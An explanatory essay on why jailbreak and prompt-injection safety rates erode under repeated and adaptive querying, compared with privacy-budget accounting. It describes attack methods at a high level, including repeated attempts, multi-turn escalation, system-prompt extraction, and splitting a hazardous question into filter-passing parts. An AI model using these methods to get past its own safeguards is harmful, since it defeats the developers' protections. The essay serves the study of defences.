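# Safety guarantees that erode under repeated querying, and how to budget for them

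## What repeated queries do to a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a stated bound on how often a safety measure fails, or on the conditions under which it fails. Developers usually establish such bounds one query at a time. They send a language model a set of requests it should refuse, count the prohibited answers, and report the rate. An attempt is one query or conversation meant to produce a prohibited result. If a model fails on one attempt in a thousand, someone who tries once has a 0.1% chance of success, while someone who tries ten thousand times has a much higher chance of succeeding at least once.

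The union bound is the more general of the two. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so if each of N attempts succeeds with probability at most p, the chance of any success is at most N × p. This holds whether or not the attempts are independent. The bound is loose, though, and it is uninformative once N reaches 1/p, because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

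An exact value needs a further assumption, that the attempts are independent: the result of one leaves the chances of the next unchanged. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001:

| Attempts (N) | Union bound | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.996% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% |
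| 10,000 | 100% | 99.995% |

The attacker reaches even odds of success at 693 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, where a 1% success rate per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts. They warn that the formula may not fit attackers who adapt or requests of unequal difficulty.

Published figures come close to the one-in-a-thousand case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. The underlying count is five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and the formula for independent attempts then gives 0.70% within ten attempts and 1.05%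 within fifteen. These are close to the reported rates, but almost any model of the risk would fit over so few attempts. The formula gives 50% for a thousand attempts, and results from only fifteen are not enough to tell whether the real rate would rise that far.

### What gets repeated

A model refuses when it declines to answer a prohibited request, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to give an answer that its training or filters should have stopped. Repeated querying here means repeated jailbreak attempts, usually measured by the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of prohibited requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. A request that yields one prohibited answer in a thousand attempts counts the same as one that yields a thousand. Some papers, such as *The Great Pretender* (2026), instead count a request only if all k attempts succeed, so the figure falls as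 k increases. For ten independent attempts, each with a one-half chance of success, the first measure gives 99.9% and the second 0.1%, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

Nguyen and colleagues show that a model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply if asked again. They gave Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in plain wording with no jailbreak, and asked each one 100 times. None of the requests succeeded when asked once. Over 100 attempts, half succeeded according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and all 50 succeeded according to a cruder check for refusal phrases. The gap between the two checks matters because judging errors accumulate over repeated queries, just as failures do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 100 harmless answers.

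Ordinary requests to a deployed model count as repeated queries, even when no one is attacking it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If each of N requests has probability p of causing a failure, the expected number of failures is N × p, whether or not the failures are independent. At one failure per million requests, a billion requests produce about a thousand failures. A monitor, meaning a classifier, model or person that checks queries or outputs for misuse or misbehaviour, faces both repeated deliberate attempts to get past it and a large volume of harmless traffic that can set off false alarms.

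A holdout is test data that an evaluator keeps hidden from developers so that scores on it stay valid. When developers repeat the evaluation, their scores become weaker evidence.

### Four processes

Safety figures can worsen with repetition for four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest process, neither the model nor the attacker changes between attempts, so each attempt has the same chance of success and the attacker gains only by making more of them. This seems to describe repeated sampling of any single request fairly well. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examined jailbreaking data on 159 harmful requests and found that the success rate for each request approached 100% exponentially with the number of attempts, as a constant chance per attempt predicts.

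The analysis is different for many requests because failure rates vary between them. For example, two models might be tested on the same 100 requests. Model A fails on each request with probability 0.1%. Model B fails on one request with probability 10% and never fails on the other 99. Both have an average failure rate of 0.1%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ASR@10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
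| ASR@1,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| ASR@10,000 | 99.995% | 1.0% |

A one-attempt test cannot distinguish these models. If attempts are independent, applying the average success rate to every request can overestimate ASR@N but not underestimate it, because 1 − (1 − p)^N is a concave function of p. Real measurements show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred, where a fixed rate would have given 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. Anthropic's card reports an extreme case from tests of computer use, in which five of 2,800 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. With equal rates, the five successes would be expected to fall in about four different scenarios.

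Uneven failure rates lower the figure for an attacker who repeatedly tries each request separately, but they slightly raise the chance of at least one failure when users send many different requests once each. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. It equals one minus the product of each request's chance of not failing. Sending all 100 requests once gives an aggregate risk of 9.5% for Model A and 10% for Model B.

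Neither of these processes changes the attacker's skill. In the third, the attacker learns from earlier answers and uses them to choose later queries. Such queries are called adaptive, and p varies from one attempt to the next. The chance of at least one success is still one minus the product of each attempt's chance of failure, but each of those chances now depends on everything that came before, so the success rate on the first attempt doesn't limit the rate on later ones. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success and doubles it after each refusal. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 72%, compared with 1% for an attacker who learns nothing.

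How fast real attackers learn has to be measured. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to roughly 45% by the eleventh level of depth. Turns within a conversation are clearly not independent, though according to the study, accumulated context may not be the only cause of the decline.

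For coding tasks, Anthropic's card reports that a fixed set of known attacks had a 0.3% success rate against Fable 5.1 within fifteen attempts. Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker that it had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, and 56.87% of that attacker's individual attempts succeeded. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, and every success was against an older model, after a filter had diverted the request to it. Additional safeguards cut the rate to 12.80%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two kinds of attack.

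Updating a benchmark's attacks can also change a published rate. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. By September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks and changed some test conditions, the same model's rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. The p in the formulas depends on both the model and the population of attacks, so it can change even when the model does not.

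The last process makes a test's scores less reliable without making the model any worse, and it can happen without a single harmful answer. Suppose an evaluator holds back 2,000 questions. If nobody used them in building a model, the model's score is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new questions, with a standard error of about one percentage point for a model that gets half of them right. If a developer scores 1,000 such models, all equally good and with unrelated errors, and keeps the best, the winner's score will overstate its accuracy by about 3.6 points, because the developer picked it for its luck on those questions.

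If the developer fixed the list of 1,000 models in advance, the union bound still gives a valid guarantee. The developer adds up the 1,000 chances of a misleading score and widens the margin of error accordingly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this fails once the choice of each new model depends on earlier scores. The bound must then cover every model the developer might have built after any possible sequence of results. If the results so far amount to k bits of information, there are up to 2^k such sequences. If the chance of being misled on any one of them is β, the bound on the overall chance is 2^k × β. With β at one in a million, ten bits of feedback raise the bound to about 0.1%. With twenty bits it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

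That is a worst case, but milder versions occur. In an experiment in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a procedure for improving AI agents kept whichever variant scored best on a reused test of 2,000 items. Of the updates it accepted, 75 (nearly 20%) were false promotions, meaning the new variant was no better on fresh data. With 10,000 items, there were still 71. The procedure nevertheless produced large real gains, so a test weakened by reuse can keep guiding development in roughly the right direction even when many of the individual decisions based on it are wrong.

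### Guarantees that do not erode

All of these processes start from a failure rate above zero, or from a test that could mislead. Some guarantees offer neither. An assistant with no connection to a bank cannot transfer money, whether a user asks once or ten million times. Zero multiplied by any N is zero, and learning from refusals gains the querier nothing, since there is no better query to find. (The guarantee can still lapse if somebody later connects the bank, but the number of queries has no bearing on that.)

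Probabilistic guarantees come in two forms that are easy to confuse:

- For every query, the chance of failure is at most β.
- The chance that any query at all fails is at most β.

Under the per-query form, N queries can bring the total risk to N × β, while under the all-queries form, β covers the whole series, however long it is and however the querier chooses the queries. Dwork and colleagues mention an example of the all-queries form, in which a data sample is large enough to guarantee accurate estimates for all functions in some limited class at once. It then makes no difference whether the analyst picks among those functions adaptively, because the risk comes from drawing the sample, which happens only once. A language model that samples its answers makes a new draw each time, so a request with any fixed chance of failure, however small, will eventually fail if someone keeps asking.

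A guarantee about the average success rate is even weaker, because "0.1% of attempts succeed" could mean that one request in a thousand succeeds every time. A querier who finds that request can repeat it and succeed on every attempt.

Nobody has offered a guarantee against jailbreaks or prompt injection that covers all inputs to a general-purpose language model. On Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier calls preventing prompt injection "impossible in the general case", though a reader commented that current architectures might be to blame and that others seem possible. The guarantees available today are averages and per-query rates, and both give less protection as queries are repeated.

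### Four views of what to do

Dwork and colleagues would count every answer against an allowance. They use differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, because these limits combine predictably even when queries depend on earlier answers. Jones and colleagues would use failure rates measured on a small scale, together with the number of attempts, to forecast risk on a large one. They extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce a failure, while Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate from how success rates vary between requests. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt argued that reusing a test is mostly harmless because developers respond mainly to convincing improvements over the previous best. Allouah and Duchi (2026) set out and then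 challenge this argument in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* Companies that sell access to models use query limits to restrict attackers, but *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that a determined customer can stretch these limits by paying for a higher tier or spreading queries over several accounts.

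## The case for counting every answer against an allowance

Privacy researchers count answers because totals that look harmless individually can together expose the records behind them. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003 for a database that holds one secret bit per person, such as whether they have a certain disease. An outsider can ask only for totals, such as the number of people over 60 who have the disease, and the system adds some error to every total before releasing it.

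*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose the database covers n people and every answer is within αn of the truth. The outsider doesn't know the secrets, but knows enough else about everyone to describe any group. They ask about every possible group, which takes 2^n questions, and then choose any list of secrets that agrees with all the answers to within αn. That list is wrong about at most 4αn people.

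A list that is wrong about more than 4αn people can't match every answer to within αn. Some of its errors are zeros that should be ones, and the rest are ones that should be zeros, so at least one of these groups has more than 2αn people. The list's total for that group is therefore off by more than 2αn. The outsider asked about that group and got an answer within αn of the true total, so the list's total must differ from the answer by more than αn. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 50, the outsider gets at least 800 secrets right.

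Nobody can ask 2^1,000 questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that an ordinary computer can carry out with a number of random questions proportional to n. It recovers all but roughly α²n² of the secrets, so it works when the errors are well below √n. For a million people, √n is 1,000, so the totals would have to be accurate to well within 0.1% of the population for the attack to work.

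A system can therefore give a few accurate answers or many rough ones, but it cannot answer everything accurately and keep the data private. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth call this limit the "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery" in a textbook that Cohen and colleagues cite. Occasional wildly inaccurate answers do not protect the data, because an attacker with enough computing power can succeed at reconstruction when only 51% of the answers are accurate. Some narrow families of questions, such as histograms, are exceptions to the limit. A system that prevents reconstruction may still not be private. For example, a system that answers from a random half of the records hides the other half completely but can reveal everything about the half it uses.

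The attacks also work in practice. Cohen and colleagues report that such attacks reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent this. They also report that the US Census Bureau's own demonstration of an attack in 2018 led it to adopt differential privacy.

### What epsilon limits

Differential privacy grew directly out of the reconstruction result. Let M be a randomized procedure that takes in a database and publishes something, and let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

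Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any output at most 10.5% more likely. By Bayes' rule, an output can multiply an observer's odds between two guesses about that record by at most e^ε. An observer who starts at 50% can reach at most 52.5% certainty when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.995% when it is 10. The cap applies even to an observer who already knows every other record, and no later analysis of the output can raise it.

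The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about ten people.

Many useful procedures meet only a looser definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant to the right-hand side:

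Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Roughly, δ is the chance that the loss exceeds ε. It has to be very small, because a procedure that publishes the whole database with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, satisfies this definition even with ε = 0. In *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010), Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan treat ε as a moderately small constant but want δ to be small enough for cryptography.

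Neither definition gives lasting protection if the system keeps answering. Suppose somebody asks for the same count 10,000 times at ε = 0.1 and gets fresh noise each time. The noise averages out, and the mean of the answers will be within 0.5 of the true count more than 99.9% of the time. A system could refuse exact repeats, but Dinur and Nissim's attacks work without them.

### How the losses add up

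Under the basic composition rule, the εs and δs of separate answers add up, so k answers that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private. When δ = 0, this follows because the probability of the whole series is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Changing one person's record multiplies each factor by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(kε).

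This argument holds for adaptive queries as well. Once the earlier answers are known, the next question is just one more question, and its answer obeys the same limit as any other. An attacker who learns along the way can spend the allowance more cleverly but cannot get more out of it than the total permits. Jailbreak success rates lack this property, which is the main reason to want a privacy-style account at all. (The same property lets statisticians protect test data that developers reuse.)

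Dwork and colleagues proved that their results hold even when the attacker chooses a new procedure and a new pair of databases at each step. The results therefore cover a person whose data goes into many unrelated releases over a lifetime. Under the basic rule, someone who appears in k releases would want each to have an ε below 1/k, and the noise in each answer would have to grow in proportion to k.

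Their advanced composition theorem makes this much cheaper. For any δ′ above zero, k answers at (ε, δ) each have a total δ of at most kδ + δ′ and a total ε of at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 with δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05. The total is 5.85, compared with 10 under the basic rule.

The saving is possible because noisy answers often mislead. If someone answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 52.5% and lies otherwise, the ratio of the two probabilities is e^0.1, so ε is 0.1. A truthful answer moves the observer's log-odds 0.1 towards the truth and a lie moves them 0.1 away, so the average gain is 0.005 per answer. Over 100 answers, the average gain is 0.5, with a typical deviation of about 1. The gain would reach the basic rule's total of 10 only if all 100 answers were truthful, which has a probability of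 about one in 10^28.

The privacy loss is thus a random walk with a slight drift towards the truth. The drift grows in proportion to k but is tiny because it depends on ε². The random part grows with √k because the steps partly cancel out. The formula's first term allows for an unlucky run, covering all but a δ′ share of cases, and the second allows for the drift. The steps don't have to be independent, because Dwork and colleagues use Azuma's inequality, which requires only a limit on the size of each step and on its average given everything so far.

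In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2015), Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath showed that, for any two neighbouring databases, the output of any differentially private procedure could come from further processing of a yes-or-no answer of this kind (with a small extra allowance for δ). They also worked out the exact worst-case total and found sequences of procedures that reach it, so no one who knows only the ε and δ of each answer can prove a tighter bound.

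The next table applies both rules to answers at ε = 0.1, again with δ′ = 0.00001.

| Answers (k) | Total ε, basic rule | Total ε, advanced rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 |

Both rules are valid, so the accountant can use whichever gives the smaller total. Here the advanced rule gives the smaller total from 29 answers onward. The total in the last row is more than ten times the total for 100 answers because the drift exceeds the random part by then. The total grows roughly as √k only while k is below about 1/ε², so a system that expects more questions has to answer each one less precisely. Ten thousand answers at ε = 0.01 use 5.80 of the allowance, about the same as 100 answers at ε = 0.1.

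These totals are still large. At ε = 5.85, an observer who starts at 50% could in principle reach 99.7% certainty. To keep the total to 1 over 100 answers, each answer can have an ε of about 0.02 under the advanced rule or 0.01 under the basic one, so typical errors are 50 or 100 people. With 10,000 answers, they are 500 people under the advanced rule and 10,000 under the basic one. The advanced rule's noise grows with the square root of the number of answers, so answering n questions about n people takes errors of around √n. Dinur and Nissim's faster attack stops working at about that level of error, so for questions like theirs there is little room for a method that adds much less noise.

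Only access to the data uses up the allowance. Reading a published answer again, or computing something new from it, uses no more of it. A data holder can therefore use the allowance once to create a synthetic database and let the public query that indefinitely. Dwork and colleagues describe a result by Avrim Blum, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth in which such a release answers far more than n² counting questions with useful accuracy. However, the known methods can require an impractical amount of computation, and the data holder has to decide in advance which questions the release should answer well.

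### Filters and odometers

The composition theorems let the analyst choose each question based on earlier answers, but they require the number of questions, and the ε and δ of each one, to be fixed before starting. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, call this restriction "generally overlooked". Few analysts plan their questions this way. Someone who keeps asking until a noisy count passes some threshold doesn't know how many questions that will take, and the number depends on the private data.

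Rogers and colleagues propose two tools for tracking privacy loss over a series of queries. A privacy filter takes a total budget at the start and stops the series before the loss can exceed it. A privacy odometer needs no budget. After every answer, it reports an upper limit on the loss so far, and with high probability all of these limits hold at once.

Under the basic rule, both amount to simple addition. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) describes the filter as a running check that the εs sum to no more than the ε budget and the δs to no more than the δ budget. With a budget of 1, an analyst could use 0.1, then 0.1, then 0.5. A request for another 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1, so the filter would refuse it before the system touched the data. Rogers and colleagues proved that this check is valid even when the analyst chooses each query's ε and δ after seeing earlier answers.

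Plugging the privacy parameters actually used into the advanced composition formula does not give a valid bound. The formula treats the accumulated privacy loss as a random walk whose length and step sizes are fixed in advance, but an analyst who can watch the walk might stop, or take larger steps, just when the loss is unusually high. Rogers and colleagues built a valid filter whose bound grows at the same rate as the advanced formula's, with somewhat worse constants. An odometer has to allow for every possible stopping point, and they proved that its bound must sometimes be looser than the filter's, though only by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the database. A data holder who can set a budget in advance therefore gets a slightly tighter bound than one who only tracks the running total.

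Later work has removed much of the penalty. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) gives filters that essentially match the advanced rule. Gaussian differential privacy does even better for some procedures. It compares the observer's task with telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centers are μ apart. A series of answers has a total of √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), so 100 answers at μ = 0.1 total 1. A filter based on this sum adds no privacy loss when the analyst chooses each μ along the way.

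This is not true of every accounting method. Modern software often tracks the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss, which gives exact totals if the loss allowed for each query is fixed in advance. The obvious filter of this kind composes the exact losses so far and compares the result with the budget. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for nearly all realistic choices of queries, an adaptive analyst can push the true loss over the budget despite this filter. In the widely used (ε, δ) version, the true parameters exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows slowly, as a power of a logarithm. The paper also improves the Gaussian filter so that, on average, it allows about 57% more ε-private queries when there are many small ones.

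Before releasing an answer, all of these filters need a figure for how much of the allowance the answer will use. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) notes that existing adaptive methods typically have information about the procedures being run. This information is easy to supply for a count with Laplace noise, but much harder to supply for a language model's answer on a dangerous subject.

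### Budgets in practice

Apple collects usage statistics from its customers' devices, and each device adds noise before sending anything. Apple sets a daily allowance for privacy loss. For emoji use, its published overview lists one report a day at ε = 4. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the software and found that it permitted a privacy loss of up to 16 a day across four applications, and renewed the allowance every day.

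Under the basic rule, 16 a day comes to 480 after 30 days and 5,840 after a year. The total keeps growing for as long as the customer takes part, so a filter that resets every day gives no lifetime guarantee. The advanced rule doesn't help, because its second term alone exceeds the basic total whenever ε is above 0.69. According to Apple's overview, the reports carry no identifier and the company doesn't store IP addresses. If nobody can link one day's reports to the next, the daily figure may be a fair measure of the risk. But then the protection depends on how Apple handles its records, and differential privacy was attractive because it didn't require that kind of trust.

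The Census Bureau instead set a fixed budget for one large publication, the 2020 census data that states use to redraw voting districts. Its first four sets of trial data used an ε of 4.0 for data on persons and 0.5 for housing units, and the next set used 10.3 and 1.9, according to the Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). Many data users feared that the noise would make the statistics unusable. The final settings, in the Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*, were 17.14 and 2.47, for a total of 19.61. Most of the last increase went to population totals and to figures on race and ethnicity, for areas down to groups of city blocks.

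Even 19.61 understates the total privacy loss. The Bureau left some figures out of that sum as a matter of policy, and it published state populations without noise. It also chose separate settings for more detailed tables, drawn from the same people's records, which it planned to publish in May 2023.

At ε = 17.14, one person's record could change the probability of an output by a factor of about 28 million. The historian Steven Ruggles, in an Associated Press story carried by News Center Maine, said the inventors of differential privacy regard an epsilon that high as "pointless". This criticism of the guarantee seems right, because a bound that loose rules out almost nothing. The data aren't necessarily exposed, since real attacks may reveal far less than the bound allows. But somebody then has to test the attacks, because the budget no longer guarantees meaningful protection.

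Breutigam and Reischuk (2026) argue in *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* that the accounting is too strict, because differential privacy protects against an observer who knows every record but one, and few real observers know so much. They assume instead that the observer knows only how the data are distributed, and they answer each question from a different random part of the database. In their examples, this allows significantly more questions for the same privacy and accuracy. But the guarantee then depends on what the observer doesn't know, which can change after publication. Census officials adopted differential privacy partly because voter lists and commercial data had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics.

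In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau's parent department, ended the experiment, at least for now. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. They must rely on "coarsening", such as rounding or merging categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but the spokesperson gave no examples when asked.

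The ban covers older techniques as well as differential privacy. In August the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called the delay a direct result of the order. As of December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) was working to release the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027.

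Without noise, the Bureau cannot keep an epsilon account. Suppose one person's record moves a count from 14 to 15, and rounding to the nearest ten moves the published figure from 10 to 20. The probability of publishing 20 goes from zero to one, and no finite epsilon allows that change. Dinur and Nissim's result also applies to rounding, because it depends on the size of the errors, not on whether they are random. The Bureau could then protect records only by publishing fewer and rougher figures. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, expects coarsening to reduce the level of detail "drastically", and told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting redistricting data unusable.

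## Whether privacy-style accounting carries over to language models

The Census Bureau knows it has to protect the answers each person gave on a form. A company that wants to prevent its language model from giving users dangerous knowledge has no comparable list of what to protect. The model learned that knowledge in training along with everything else, much of it has legitimate uses, and a user may be able to work out a forbidden answer from several permitted ones.

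Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, try to extend privacy accounting to this last problem. In their example, someone wants to swindle elderly people. A model should refuse to explain how, but the person can ask which scams are common and, in a separate conversation, how strangers win each other's trust. A filter that checks one answer at a time would rightly pass both answers.

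The paper distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a prohibited output, which is what jailbreak success rates count. An inferential adversary wants information, whether or not any single output breaks a rule. A model could therefore have an ASR@N of zero for every N and still give an inferential adversary all the information they need.

### Leakage and censorship

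To measure the second kind of success, Glukhov and colleagues take a harmful question with one correct answer. They compare the attacker's belief in that answer before consulting the model (p₀) and afterwards (p₁). The impermissible information leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p₁ corrects this. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

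A provider satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if the expected leakage over any k queries an attacker sends is at most ε. This must hold for every attacker in a specified set, whose members differ in their prior beliefs.

This ε gives a weaker guarantee than the ε in differential privacy, because it limits only the average leakage and not what any particular output can reveal. Suppose fully disclosing a harmful answer counts as a leakage of 2. A filter that fully discloses the answer 5% of the time, and otherwise returns a blank, has an expected leakage of 0.1. This filter closely resembles the procedure that publishes a whole database with probability δ. Differential privacy also covers observers with any prior beliefs, while here someone has to decide which attackers to include.

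If each answer on its own leaks at most ε, Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers together leak at most

kε + (a term for the dependence between answers).

For each answer after the first, the extra term adds the information that answer shares with the earlier ones, given the correct answer to the harmful question. If the answers are independent given that correct answer, the term is zero and the leaks add up, as under the basic composition rule.

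The term can also account for the entire leak. Suppose the secret is a single bit, and the model also knows the result of a coin toss that the attacker hasn't seen. One answer reveals the toss, and another reveals whether the toss matches the secret. Either answer alone leaks nothing, so kε is zero, but the two together reveal the secret. The same is true of a set of instructions split across two answers when neither half is useful alone.

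Differential privacy avoids this by adding fresh noise to every answer, but a language model's answers all draw on the same body of knowledge. The paper gives conditions under which the dependence vanishes, but no way to measure it when it doesn't. (The theorem also takes the k queries as a fixed list, although the attack in the paper's own experiments writes its second batch of questions after reading the answers to the first.)

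### The cost to honest users

The defence that Glukhov and colleagues propose shows how much usefulness a model could lose under such a guarantee. It adapts randomized response, a technique for protecting people who answer surveys. The user gets the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise a safe string such as a blank. Setting t to ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak keeps each answer's expected leakage within ε.

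Suppose the worst answer would score 2, and the provider wants a total leakage of at most 0.5 over ten queries, with no dependence between answers. Each answer can then leak 0.05, so t is 2.5%, and honest users get a real reply to only one question in 40 wherever the provider uses this defence. A patient attacker who keeps asking the same question has even odds of getting a real reply within 28 tries, which doesn't contradict the guarantee because it covers only ten queries.

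The paper also proves a limit for all defences, including cleverer ones that might do better. An honest user can learn from an answer at most the sum of ε, whatever part of their question would still be open to someone who knew the harmful answer, and anything the reply reveals about permissible conclusions. For example, a doctor who needs exactly the same information as a poisoner can learn very little.

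### The test on hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. For the paper's first version, Glukhov and colleagues (2024) picked 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter, Llama Guard, flagged as unsafe. A small model tried to answer each one with help from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, behind the same filter. The small model could send the larger one up to six questions, and the researchers ran this splitting attack five times per WMDP question. For comparison, they also ran PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method.

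| Method and small model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Filter alarms per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Splitting, Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR, Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

With natural logarithms, a rise in belief from 25% to 81% would score 0.95. Splitting the question leaked more than jailbreaking in all four pairings of subject and model, and it set off fewer alarms. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in every pairing except chemistry with Mistral (p = 0.32).

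The 2025 version expanded the test to 744 questions, with four larger models and three small ones, and splitting again leaked more on average. This result held even for a version of Llama that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous material, which had cut the model's own score on WMDP from 66% to 37.5%.

So permitted answers can add up to a prohibited one, though the experiments don't show the extent of this. Six questions is a small number, and in a multiple-choice test the attacker only has to recognize the right answer. The leakage score compares belief before and after, so it also counts anything the small model gained just by working through the problem in steps. The attack was also less effective on some questions. If the answer is a single number that somebody has to look up, it may not be possible to split the question into permitted parts.

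### Counting queries in bits

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, start from the leakage and work out how many queries an attacker needs. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn some hidden property T from what the model displays, Z. The mutual information I between the two is the average number of bits that one query reveals about T. A yes-or-no property with even odds holds one bit, so a query that settles it completely has I = 1. According to their theorem, an attacker who wants an error rate of at most ε needs at least

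log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, even if the queries are adaptive.

With such a formula, a provider could set a query budget by measuring I, choosing an acceptable risk and calculating how many queries to allow. The paper was a Spotlight at NeurIPS 2025. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, from MBZUAI, the authors' university, presents the formula as a way to predict the fewest queries an attacker needs. *Spore* (2026), which studies how private data can be extracted from models, adopts it unchanged.

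Kaneko and Baldwin tested it on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to extract hidden system prompts, jailbreak the models, and recover text they had trained the models to forget, with a cap of 2,000 queries. They ran only the jailbreaks on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. They plotted the number of queries each attack needed against I, with both on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is proportional to 1/I, the slope is −1.

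The average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03 for adaptive attacks and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that ignored earlier answers. Attacks also needed far fewer queries when the model displayed more. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Also seeing the model's probabilities for each piece of text cut this to about a hundred, and seeing its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

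### Why the formula is not a minimum

The formula fails in the simplest case. Suppose one query reveals a yes-or-no property, so I is 1. The attacker then needs only one query to learn the property without error. But the formula gives log₂(100), or about 6.6, queries for a 1% error rate, and this number grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

The mistake is in the last steps of the proof, which begins with Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how well anyone can guess from partial information. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, and N queries, it gives

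N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε),

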